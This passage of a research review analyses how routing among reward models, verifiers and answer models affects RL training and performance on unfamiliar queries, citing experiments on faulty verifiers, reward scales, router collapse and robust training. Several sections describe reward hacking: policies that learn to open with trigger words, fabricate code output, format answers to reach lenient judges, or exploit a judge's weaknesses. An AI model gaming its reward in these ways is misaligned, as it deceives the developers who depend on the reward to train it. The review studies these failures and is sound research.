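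Systematic errors can be far worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic and built specific faults into an otherwise correct verifier. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but when it was "python", the policy began writing code with invented output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

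Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Before training, they take the responses that contain the word and calculate how much better or worse than average they score under the correct verifier. If the word is common and tends to appear in worse responses, training on it causes collapse. If it tends to appear in better ones, the policy improves for a while and then stalls, because almost all its responses already earn full reward.

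The clearest evidence against judging an evaluator by its error rate comes from another fault in the same study. When the verifier accepted answers just above or below the correct number, the policy's performance plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the faulty region, and the verifier made fewer errors at the start of training. But the policy ended up worse, probably because the one-sided reward taught it to aim consistently too high or too low.

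Wrongly rejecting answers is usually safer than wrongly accepting them. If a verifier rejects every answer from one domain, all the rewards in a GRPO group are zero, so there is nothing to compare and the policy doesn't learn from those prompts. This would happen if a router sent essays to an exact-match verifier. But if it sent math problems to a judge that scores style, it could train the policy to write polished wrong answers.

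Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a correct one during training. Using the correct one every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept the behavior that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By analogy, a router that only occasionally picks the right evaluator for a domain may prevent lasting harm from some faulty evaluators but not others.

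Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a fault closer to everyday practice, in which particular questions have wrong reference answers. They first removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset that were not clearly wrong, and took the wrong references from the model's own mistakes. Math accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. This is much milder than the tax example because a wrong reference rejects the right answer and every wrong answer except one, which leaves J only slightly below zero instead of reversing the reward. Methods that correct for random noise didn't help. With 50% of references wrong, the best of five improved algorithms only matched plain GRPO, more than three points below training on clean data.

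The strongest contrary evidence is a preregistered experiment by Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, always accept certain wrong programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these tests and again with about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet accuracy on new problems was only 0.20 points lower than with the stricter tests, and the preregistered analysis put the loss at no more than 0.75 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs also didn't grow during the 400 training steps. These programs looked like genuine attempts that failed in many different ways, so the policy had no single error pattern to learn.

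Recurring errors are harmful mainly when they share a pattern that the policy can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the studies they survey, but they warn that 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and that some Qwen models have improved on math benchmarks even with random rewards. When a router picks the wrong evaluator, that evaluator's accuracy on the domain isn't enough to predict the damage. Scattered mistakes slow the policy's learning, but an evaluator that consistently overrates confident answers can train the policy to be confident.

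### Scores on different scales

So far a reward of 1 has meant the same thing whichever evaluator gave it, but this need not hold for reward models. Liu and colleagues explain that training fixes only the differences between a reward model's scores, so one model may score everything 10 points higher than another. The effect on routing follows from arithmetic, but none of the experiments described here measures it.

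If the router picks one evaluator per prompt, an added constant does no systematic harm because it drops out of the expected gradient, just as ε did. It can still make individual updates noisier if the algorithm subtracts an average over the whole batch. Differences in spread do change the expected gradient. A reward model whose scores are spread ten times as widely will move the policy ten times as much on the prompts it handles. The calibrated reward in Meta's mixture of judges removes added constants but only limits differences in spread.

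GRPO removes differences in spread by dividing by the standard deviation, which causes a problem when the router picks the wrong evaluator. Suppose a suitable evaluator scores four responses 5, 3, 3 and 1, while an unsuitable one scores them almost equally, at 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01. After normalization, each evaluator's top-scored response gets an advantage of 1.41 and its bottom-scored response gets −1.41. The second evaluator's tiny and possibly meaningless differences have as much influence as the first one's large ones, and here they reverse the ranking.

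Choosing an evaluator separately for each response is even riskier. Suppose reward model F gives an average response 10 and reward model G gives it 0. For one prompt, the router sends a good response to G, which scores it 2, and a poor response to F, which scores it 7. Each score is correct on its model's own scale, but the poor response scores 5 points higher, so the update makes it more likely. Pairwise labels avoid this problem as long as one evaluator compares both responses.

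### When the policy affects which evaluator it gets

When a router takes the response as input, the policy's writing can affect which judge scores it. Suppose two judges each accept 95% of right answers, but a strict one accepts 10% of wrong answers and a lenient one accepts 40%. The router has learned to send heavily formatted responses to the lenient judge. A wrong answer then receives an average reward of 0.10 in plain prose and 0.40 with headings and bullet points. The policy can raise its reward on problems it can't solve by formatting its answers, even though neither judge's scores depend on formatting. If it formats every answer, J falls from 0.85 to 0.55.

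This incentive largely disappears when one evaluator compares both responses, as in Wu and Lu's router. Every pair has one winner, so the policy gains nothing overall by reaching a lenient judge. But the policy's style can still drift for other reasons and send more pairs to an evaluator that judges them poorly. Only a router that ignores the responses rules out both effects. This too is inferred from how such routers work, and neither Wu and Lu nor the studies of faulty evaluators test it. The closest evidence comes from two studies of policies trained against a single judge.

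In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each type of bad response and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses per step to get each weakness's exposure, which is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. The weakness with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of those runs. The policies were small, and Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned them to produce the bad responses more often, because without this preparation no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

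A router would add a third factor, the share of these bad responses that it sends to the vulnerable judge. Suppose a weakness appears in 2% of 256 responses per step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1. If the router sends only a fifth of such responses to that judge, and the others reject them, exposure drops to 0.6. In the main runs, the policies exploited no weakness with an exposure below 1.92, though that threshold comes from one small policy and may not hold elsewhere. So routing could protect the policy by reducing its exposure to each judge's weaknesses, provided that the policy doesn't learn to write in a way that gets its responses sent to the vulnerable judge.

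Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so gets a large advantage. Unfamiliar domains are likely to be hard for both the policy and the router, so misrouting may well occur on the same prompts as exploitation. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploitable in all three runs on hard prompts, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploitable in only one. A router trained to pick the more accurate judge would therefore have increased the risk of exploitation.

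Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies deceived a judge less deeply if it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of policy and judge). Wang trained two small policies on grade-school math with judges that saw each solution but no reference answer. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while the policy's accuracy on them fell from 33% to 25%. None of the pairings gained more than four points in accuracy on average. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on the correct answers instead, so the judges were the reason it gained less in its pairings. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with that reward.

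The two results are compatible. Wang's policies mostly wrote plausible solutions with mistakes in them, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a fair measure of how well it catches such mistakes. The weaknesses in the other study involve odd responses that rarely appear in ordinary tests, so accuracy on those tests is a poor measure of them. An evaluator router trained on normal preference pairs likewise learns little about how to handle odd responses.

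### A direct test with 2,939 labeled pairs

Wu and Lu measured most directly how routing affects trained behavior. In normal training, nobody knows whether the chosen reward model labeled a new pair correctly, so they replayed the 2,939 human-labeled pairs from RewardBench 2. They had each method label the pairs, then trained a policy on those labels with DPO. This let them measure both the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the resulting policy. The AlpacaEval-2 score is the policy's win rate against the starting model on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so 50 means no change.

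| Labeling method | Correct labels | AlpacaEval-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline and online router combined | 88.23% | 57.63 |
| Offline router only | 87.92% | 56.72 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 87.65% | 56.14 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B alone | 85.88% | 55.83 |
| Online router only | 85.68% | 55.78 |
| Majority vote | 85.64% | 55.66 |
| Majority vote, disputed pairs count less | 85.64% | 56.19 |
| LASeR | 85.54% | 55.20 |
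| Skywork-Qwen3-0.6B alone | 85.34% | 55.28 |
| Random router | 84.48% | 53.55 |
| Mistral-RM alone | 77.61% | 53.05 |

Wu and Lu's main text compares only the three versions of their own router, which have routing accuracies of 85.68%, 87.92% and 88.23% and win rates of 55.78%, 56.72% and 57.63%. They take this as confirmation that better routing explains the better policy. The two measures do rise together, but three unrelated pairs of numbers would fall in the same order one time in six. The sizes of the gains fit the explanation less well. The second version corrected about 66 labels and added 0.94 points, while the third corrected nine more and added 0.91. Nine corrections are unlikely to have helped as much as 66. A win rate near 57% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than either gain, and Wu and Lu report one score per method without error bars.

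The evidence is stronger across all eleven methods, whose label accuracies and AlpacaEval-2 scores have a rank correlation of 0.92. More accurate labels therefore tended to go with better policies. However, the methods share the same four reward models, so they aren't eleven independent tests. The two versions of the majority vote also produced equally accurate labels, but their policies scored half a point apart, a difference that may be due to the weighting or to chance.

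The random router's result fits poorly with the argument that scattered errors do little harm. The router picks evaluators by chance, so its errors should recur less than those of any fixed choice. Yet the policy trained with it scored 1.7 points lower than the one trained with Skywork alone, whose labels were less than a point more accurate. With a single run per method, this difference could be noise, but it does not support the idea that choosing evaluators at random protects the policy.

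Wu and Lu didn't train a policy on the human labels, which would have shown how much the remaining 12% of errors hurt the policy's performance. The replayed responses also came from other models, so the policy could not influence the router or exploit a reward model. They report only the overall share of wrong labels for each policy. A sharper test would use the same 2,939 pairs and reverse 10% of the human labels, once at random and once all within a single domain, then train a policy on each version and compare the two on that domain.

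## How much routers lose on unfamiliar queries

An evaluator router's mistakes do the most damage when they recur on one kind of prompt, which is likely to happen in a domain missing from its training data. Wu and Lu tested the same offline router on familiar and unfamiliar preference pairs. It was almost nine points more accurate than the best single reward model, chosen in hindsight, on familiar pairs, but only about a quarter of a point more accurate on unfamiliar ones. They suspect that the router's training data was too small or covered too few domains, but they didn't test this. Studies of answer routers, which researchers have tested on unfamiliar queries much more often, offer better-supported explanations.

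### An evaluator router on two test sets

The familiar pairs come from the test split of HelpSteer3, one of the router's two training datasets, and the unfamiliar ones from RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracy in %:

| Method | Familiar (1,723 pairs) | Unfamiliar (2,939 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle router | 100 | 100 |
| Offline router | 90.31 | 87.92 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the best single model in hindsight | 81.43 | 87.65 |
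| Majority vote | 83.17 | 85.64 |
| Random router | 79.80 | 84.48 |

The oracle scores 100% because Wu and Lu filtered both test sets, dropping every pair that all four reward models misjudged. This raises all the scores and widens the gaps between them, but doesn't change which method is ahead. If the filter removed a tenth of a test set, a score of 88% on the rest would be about 79% on the whole set.

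The four reward models do better on the remaining unfamiliar pairs than on the remaining familiar ones, since the random router scores almost five points higher on them. A router that kept its skill should therefore have gained, so the router's 2.4-point drop understates its loss. A better measure is how much of the gap between the best single reward model and the oracle the router closes. It closes 48% of the gap on familiar pairs (8.88 of 18.57 points) and 2% on unfamiliar pairs (0.27 of 12.35 points). Its lead over the best single reward model fell from 153 pairs to 8.

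The results by domain show where the eight pairs come from. The number of pairs in each domain follows from the percentages.

| Domain | Pairs | Random router | Offline router | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Best reward model for the domain, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 957 | 79.94 | 84.85 | 84.33 | 84.33 |
| Precise instruction following | 282 | 65.96 | 65.60 | 68.44 | 70.92 |
| Math | 372 | 82.80 | 86.83 | 81.18 | 90.05 |
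| Safety | 1,000 | 92.80 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 97.60 |
| Focus | 328 | 87.80 | 92.07 | 95.73 | 95.73 |
| All | 2,939 | 84.48 | 87.92 | 87.65 | 89.55 |

Compared with GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the router got 21 more pairs right on math, 5 more on factuality and 2 more on safety, but 12 fewer on focus and 8 fewer on precise instruction following. The router therefore retained some useful information about math. Its net gain across the five categories was eight pairs, but the two methods must have differed on at least 48, and chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about seven with that many disagreements.

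On precise instruction following, where a response must obey an exact rule, the router judged 185 of 282 pairs correctly, one fewer than choosing a reward model at random. With a gap this small, the router wasn't consistently sending pairs to the wrong models, but its choices didn't help either. Sending every pair to Skywork-Qwen3-0.6B would have given 200 correct judgments.

A lookup table that sent each domain to its best reward model would have scored 89.55%, well above the router that read both responses. The comparison isn't fair, because filling in the table requires the test results. But the gap shows that the router missed differences between whole domains, which should be easier to learn than differences between individual pairs.

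When Wu and Lu replaced the 135-million-parameter encoder with a 500-million-parameter one, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs rose only from 87.92% to 88.06%, a gain of four pairs. The router's lead on familiar pairs may overstate its skill, because HelpSteer3's test split comes from the same labeling effort as much of the training data. The router could have gained there by learning which reward models agree with those annotators.

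### Why similar queries can mislead a router

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, traced how answer routers fail on new kinds of task. They used two collections of recorded results. RouterBench holds 34,771 prompts from seven test sets, with the answers of 11 models, and SPROUT holds 43,887 prompts from six test sets, with the answers of 13. Each test set counts as one family. The records include how well each model did on each prompt and what the answer cost, so Torti and colleagues could score any router without generating new answers. The score is

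utility = reward − λ · cost

averaged over 13 values of λ, from zero, where only quality matters, to values at which cheap models usually win.

The simplest router uses a text encoder to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. For a new prompt, it finds the 100 closest training prompts, averages each model's utility on them and picks the model with the highest average.

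The router works well on familiar families of prompts. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a prompt's neighbors came from its own family, and the router's utility was 0.7282, against 0.6994 for the best single model chosen in advance. But a table that assigns one model to each family reached 0.7212 without comparing any prompts, so knowing which test set a prompt came from was enough to get about three quarters of the router's gain.

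Torti and colleagues then held out one family at a time, training the router on the others and testing it on the missing one. With no prompts from the same family in the training data, a prompt's neighbors came mostly from a single other family, which supplied 78.4% of them on average on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. The router lost its lead over the best single model chosen in advance, scoring 0.6615 against 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT. The single model's score also fell, because the model that offered the best value on the training families did not always offer the best value on the new one.

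The neighbors predicted poorly because a model that does well on one query may not do well on another with a similar meaning. Suppose the training data contains multiple-choice law questions and free-form coding tasks, and a user asks for a draft lease. The closest neighbors would be the law questions, but a model that is good at answering multiple-choice questions may write a bad lease.

To test this, Torti and colleagues checked whether the training family that best predicted the differences between models on each held-out family also supplied the most neighbors. On RouterBench, it did in 7 of 91 combinations of held-out family and cost penalty, while picking one of the six training families at random would give about 15. On SPROUT, it did in 21 of 78, while chance would give about 16. These combinations reuse the same few families, so they can't show that similarity is worse than chance,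 but they give no sign that it is a reliable guide.

### Two remedies for new families

One remedy is to stop relying on a single family. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability p(f|x) that prompt x belongs to training family f. For a prompt from a new family, these probabilities serve as weights:

estimated utility of model m = Σ p(f|x) · (average utility of m on family f)

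Suppose the classifier gives a new prompt weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three families. A cheap model has average utilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50 on them, and a strong model has 0.68, 0.65 and 0.60. A router that used only the first family would pick the cheap model. The weighted averages are 0.59 for the cheap model and 0.66 for the strong one, so the router picks the strong one, because the cheap model's slight advantage on the closest family doesn't make up for its lower utility on the other two.

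The other remedy changes how the router represents a prompt. Torti and colleagues ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the hidden state at the last token, without generating an answer. The table compares these hidden states with the text encoder on held-out families. Ridge regression is a linear formula that predicts each model's utility.

| Router | RouterBench, text encoder | RouterBench, hidden states | SPROUT, text encoder | SPROUT, hidden states |
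|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Family weighting | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| Best single model, chosen in advance | 0.6618 | 0.6618 | 0.7575 | 0.7575 |

Together, the two remedies reached 0.7157 on RouterBench and 0.7767 on SPROUT, the highest scores in the table. Torti and colleagues chose layer 21 after exploring RouterBench, so SPROUT is the fairer test of hidden states. The nearest-neighbor router gained about half as much on SPROUT as on RouterBench. Ridge regression beat the best single model even with the text encoder, so not every router needed a remedy.

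Hidden states are better than a text encoder at finding neighbors that match the prompt's format, multiple-choice or free-form. On RouterBench, 99.9% of neighbors matched with hidden states, against 76.4% with the text encoder. On SPROUT, the shares were 90.2% and 58.9%. To test how much this matters, Torti and colleagues kept the text encoder but allowed only neighbors with the right format. This recovered 92% of the gain from hidden states on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT, so hidden states also carry other useful information that nobody has yet identified.

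The results at λ = 0 matter most for evaluator routing, because only answer quality counts there. In the held-out-family tests, no router beat the best single model chosen in advance. On RouterBench, that model scored 0.7921, while an oracle scored 0.9189. Even on familiar families, the nearest-neighbor router with the text encoder scored only 0.7925, compared with 0.7922 for the best single model.

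The gains in the table therefore come from spending less. On RouterBench, they come largely from predicting cost better. Using hidden states only for the cost estimates raised the nearest-neighbor score to 0.6965, while using them only for the reward estimates raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, better reward estimates mattered more.

A router can beat the strongest model on quality alone only by finding the queries where that model fails and a weaker one succeeds. Torti and colleagues note that the collections record only one response per model and prompt, so some of these cases may be luck, which no router could learn to predict.

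### Hindsight changes the verdict

The best single model in the previous tests was chosen in advance. Many comparisons instead pick it from the test results, and Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much that matters. They studied answer routers for safety, which try to send each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully. Their main data are the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, from a benchmark called HELM Safety. They held out whole categories for testing and repeated the test with many random pools of two, three or five models, and with all 44. The table gives the share of harmful responses:

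| Models in the pool | Best single model, in hindsight | Router | Best single model, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

For every pool size, the same router does worse than the model picked in hindsight but better than the one picked in advance. The figures in the hindsight column are lower than any real choice could achieve, because a new model is picked for each held-out group of categories. With 44 models, every group had at least one model with no harmful responses, but across all 393 requests, even the safest model responded harmfully to 3.3%.

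Picking the model in hindsight helps much more when the queries are unfamiliar. Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests in two ways. The hindsight choice added 0.3 to 3.0 points when the split was random and 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were held out. With the random split, the router beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

Beating the advance choice sounds like a success for routing, but the router achieved it almost without routing. It ranks the models by

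score of model i = w · (predicted risk on this request) + (1 − w) · (average predicted risk of model i)

and training picks the weight w that works best on held-out categories. With pools of three or more models, training always chose w = 0, so the router ignored the request. With pools of two, it sent a group's requests to more than one model in only 0.5% of the pools. In 91% of the two-model tests, it served exactly the model that a developer would have chosen in advance, and the median difference between them was zero for every pool size. The router's average lead comes from the remaining cases, where it usually settled on a different single model that happened to be safer.

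Setting w to zero made sense because the predictions were weak. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how often a harmful case got a higher predicted risk than a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate was 86% with a random split but 65% with categories held out. Replacing simple word frequencies with an 8-billion-parameter encoder raised the 65% only to 69%. As with Wu and Lu's encoder, a larger model helped much less than training on the categories being tested.

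The hindsight effect varies a lot. Removing one category, copyright, shrank the extra advantage hindsight gives under shift from 4.1 to 1.1 points for pools of two. Only three of seven safety datasets met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had preregistered. On a general routing benchmark with a full pool of 20 models, hindsight gave no advantage, even when whole datasets were held out.

Wu and Lu's comparison would probably hold if the single reward model were chosen in advance, but only narrowly. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best single reward model on both of their test sets, so a developer who picked it from the familiar results would have gotten the same 87.65% on the unfamiliar pairs. But it beat Skywork-Qwen3-0.6B by only five pairs on the familiar set. A developer who had picked Skywork would have scored 85.34% on the unfamiliar pairs, and the router's lead would have been 2.6 points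 instead of 0.3.

### Routers that settle on one model without any shift

A router that always picks the same model on unfamiliar queries may already do so on familiar ones. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested several answer routers on RouterBench with a growing budget. As the budget grew, the routers sent more queries to GPT-4, in some cases nearly all of them. An oracle that picks the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. The routers also overused GPT-4 on their training queries, so unfamiliar queries can't be the only cause.

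Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into the model's average over all queries and a remainder that depends on the query. When a cheap and an expensive model did equally well, a regression-based router favored the expensive one 97.6% of the time. It did so 98.6% of the time using only the averages and 46.0% of the time using only the remainders. The router had learned which models are good overall but little about which queries each model is good on.

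Picking GPT-4 usually gave a good answer at too high a price, because several models with different prices did equally well on 94.7% of RouterBench queries. When Lai and colleagues trained a router to prefer the cheaper of two equally good models, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89% of the cost, but its peak accuracy was no higher than earlier routers'.

A router that sends nearly every query to a weak model loses accuracy. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes an answer router that learned to pick the smallest model in its pool almost every time. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the queries in Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the router could be right that often by always choosing it. Removing the length features from the router's 13 inputs, or keeping only those features, left its accuracy at 79.3%.

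On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the collapsed router fell about 8 points short of an oracle. On harder questions it fell further short, by 28 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 44 on MedQA, which tests medical knowledge. Part of these gaps is luck, since the oracle gets credit whenever any model guesses right.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy training labels, since one model's result on one query is weak evidence of which model suits similar queries. To average out the noise, it groups queries by meaning and trains the router on how well each model does across the group. The paper reports better results than other routers on math and coding. But grouping by meaning also made the nearest-neighbor router choose poorly on held-out families, so the fix may not help with a new domain.

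### Robustness benchmarks for answer routers

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many answer routers under the same conditions. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested three routers trained on preference data and two commercial ones on categories such as coding, translation, math and jailbreaking. The routers often chose a model by the query's category alone. One sent every coding and math query to the strongest model, even those a simpler model could have handled. It also sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models, which made unsafe answers more likely.

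*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 models and more than 400,000 recorded results from 21 datasets. Many routing methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The choice of text encoder had little effect. The routers fell well short of the oracle, mainly because they failed to find the few models that could answer a given query.

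*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar queries more directly. It introduces RouterXBench, a benchmark for routers that decide whether a small model can handle a query or a large one should. A router's score is how often it ranks a query that the small model gets right above one that it gets wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. A router that reads the small model's hidden states scored 68.7% on familiar test sets and 65.5% on unfamiliar ones, while one that uses a separate text encoder scored 59.5% and 55.2%. This agrees with the advantage of hidden states on held-out families, although each figure comes from a single training run.

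The loss of three to four points looks mild, but the unfamiliar test sets were close relatives of the familiar ones. Magpie contains general instructions like Alpaca's, MATH contains competition problems like some of those in Big-Math, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Wu and colleagues also trained the hidden-state router on one, two and then all three of the familiar datasets, which gives a better idea of what happens in a new domain:

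| Test set | Trained on Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | Alpaca, Big-Math and MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 71.9% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Magpie | 72.8% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Big-Math | 49.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| MATH | 58.0% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU | 49.4% | 51.1% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.4% | 49.6% | 61.2% |

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse training data makes routers robust. The router was robust in the sense that adding a domain didn't hurt its performance on the others. But on most test sets it did no better than guessing until its training data included the same kind of task. For example, training on general instructions and math didn't help it on knowledge questions. Training on general instructions did help somewhat on MATH, but otherwise diversity helped by covering more domains. The router could still do no better than guessing on a domain outside all three datasets.

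### From answer routers to evaluator routers

Testing an evaluator router on a random split of one dataset will overstate how well it handles new domains, and picking the baseline from the test results will make the router look worse than it is. A developer can avoid both problems by holding out whole domains and choosing the best single evaluator as the baseline before looking at the test results.

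Misleading neighbors might also explain Wu and Lu's result, but this is a conjecture. Their router doesn't look up neighbors, and they didn't examine which training pairs resemble the RewardBench 2 pairs. A similar failure is plausible because the router's encoder still has to place unfamiliar pairs somewhere among familiar ones. For evaluators, the counterpart of answer format might be how the two responses differ. For example, a pair in which one response breaks a formatting rule could sit close to training pairs on the same topic whose responses differ in their facts. The router would then pick a reward model that is good at judging facts.

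Hidden states are worth trying for the same reason. Reward models are usually language models, so a router could read the hidden states of one of them instead of using a small separate encoder. None of the tests described here used hidden states to route queries to evaluators.

The failure to beat the strongest model on quality may carry over too. At λ = 0 on RouterBench, the oracle was 12.7 points ahead of the best single model, close to the 12.35-point gap on Wu and Lu's unfamiliar pairs. The routers closed almost none of either gap. Three of the four reward models lead in at least one RewardBench 2 domain, but choosing the best model for each domain would raise accuracy only from 87.65% to 89.55%. Even a router that recognized every new domain would therefore gain little from this pool unless it also found differences within domains.

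Router collapse also has different consequences for evaluators. When several evaluators would label a pair correctly, it doesn't matter which one the router picks, except for the compute used. A router that collapses onto the best evaluator does no worse than having no router. But if it collapses onto an evaluator that was best only on familiar data, the policy trains on that evaluator's errors in every new domain.

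How much harm this does depends on whether accuracy in any domain falls below 50%, because below that point training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The router's accuracy was lowest in precise instruction following, at 65.6%. If the errors were random, the policy would still learn in the right direction there, but the training signal would be about 31% as strong as it would be without errors. However, the 65.6% excludes the pairs that all four reward models misjudged, and Wu and Lu report only how many pairs were left. If the filter removed a quarter of the pairs in that domain, the router's accuracy on the full set would be 49%.

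## Training a router in advance for the worst plausible shift

A developer who expects unfamiliar queries but has no examples of them can still prepare a router for some changes. One approach is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well on the least favorable of many reweighted versions of its training data. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses DRO to train a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). RACER's two evaluators are the same judge in two modes: a reasoning mode, which generates lengthy reasoning before the verdict, and a non-reasoning mode, which gives only a short explanation. For each preference pair, the router decides whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

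### When reasoning makes a judge more accurate

Reasoning helps most when the judge has to check something step by step. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model with both modes, on RewardBench. They also tried giving it a written rubric for each category instead of letting it reason. The table gives accuracy in %, and the last column compares the computation used with and without reasoning:

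| Category | No reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning | Reasoning | Computation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 1.5 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 1.5 times |
| Math and code | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 | 2.5 times |

Reasoning added 19 points on math and code but only one on ordinary chat. On safety, the rubric worked better than reasoning and took less computation, so a router limited to the two modes could not choose the best option there.

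Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning helped most on math and code, but it added little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one example, the judge had to count the factors of 7 in the numbers up to 50. Without reasoning, it preferred a detailed response that miscounted the two factors in 49. With reasoning, it counted the factors itself and picked the correct response. On a medical question, however, reasoning led the judge to consider side issues and abandon the correct verdict.

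The pattern can reverse when the judge gets a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small judges compare solutions with a reference. On math, verdicts of at most 10 tokens were more accurate than long reasoning for 8 of the 13 judges that could do both, probably because the task had become matching numbers. On general questions, long reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13. A router that learned "use reasoning for math" from pairs without references could therefore choose badly once references were available.

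The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that raising GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to maximum effort increased its agreement with reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 with four times as much reasoning. On one task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a group of recent judges including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 averaged 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. Gains also appear outside math and code. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), high effort raised a judge's score on pairs of clinical notes from 0.546 to 0.669.

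How much a router can save depends on whether developers measure generated tokens or computation. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens that the judge generates, and Qwen3-4B generates about six times as many when it reasons on nearly every pair as when it never reasons. Jayarao and colleagues count computation, which includes reading the prompt and both responses, and their ratios for the same model are only 1.5 to 2.5.

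### From average accuracy to worst-case accuracy

The simplest router would be the judge itself. Zhang and colleagues prompted each judge, in non-reasoning mode, to decide whether it needed to reason about a pair. Judges of all three sizes output "yes" more than 99% of the time, so this saved almost no computation.

They therefore train a separate router, which reads the prompt and both responses and outputs a probability of choosing reasoning. For every training pair they run both modes and record a reward r, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and a cost c, scaled so that non-reasoning costs 1. The basic version of the router, called ACER, solves

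maximize the average of r, with the average of c at most C

where C is the budget. RACER replaces both averages with worst cases. Let rᵢ and cᵢ be the router's expected reward and cost on pair i. The problem becomes

maximize the lowest Σ wᵢ·rᵢ, with the highest Σ vᵢ·cᵢ at most C

The weights w and v each sum to 1 and can be any weights within a set KL divergence δ of the original data, where each of the n pairs has weight 1/n. For w, this means

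Σ wᵢ · log(n·wᵢ) ≤ δ

The query mix that lowers accuracy the most may not be the one that raises cost the most.

The worst weights for accuracy are wᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/τ), and the worst weights for cost are vᵢ proportional to exp(cᵢ/τ). A lower temperature τ concentrates the weights more on bad cases and corresponds to a larger δ.

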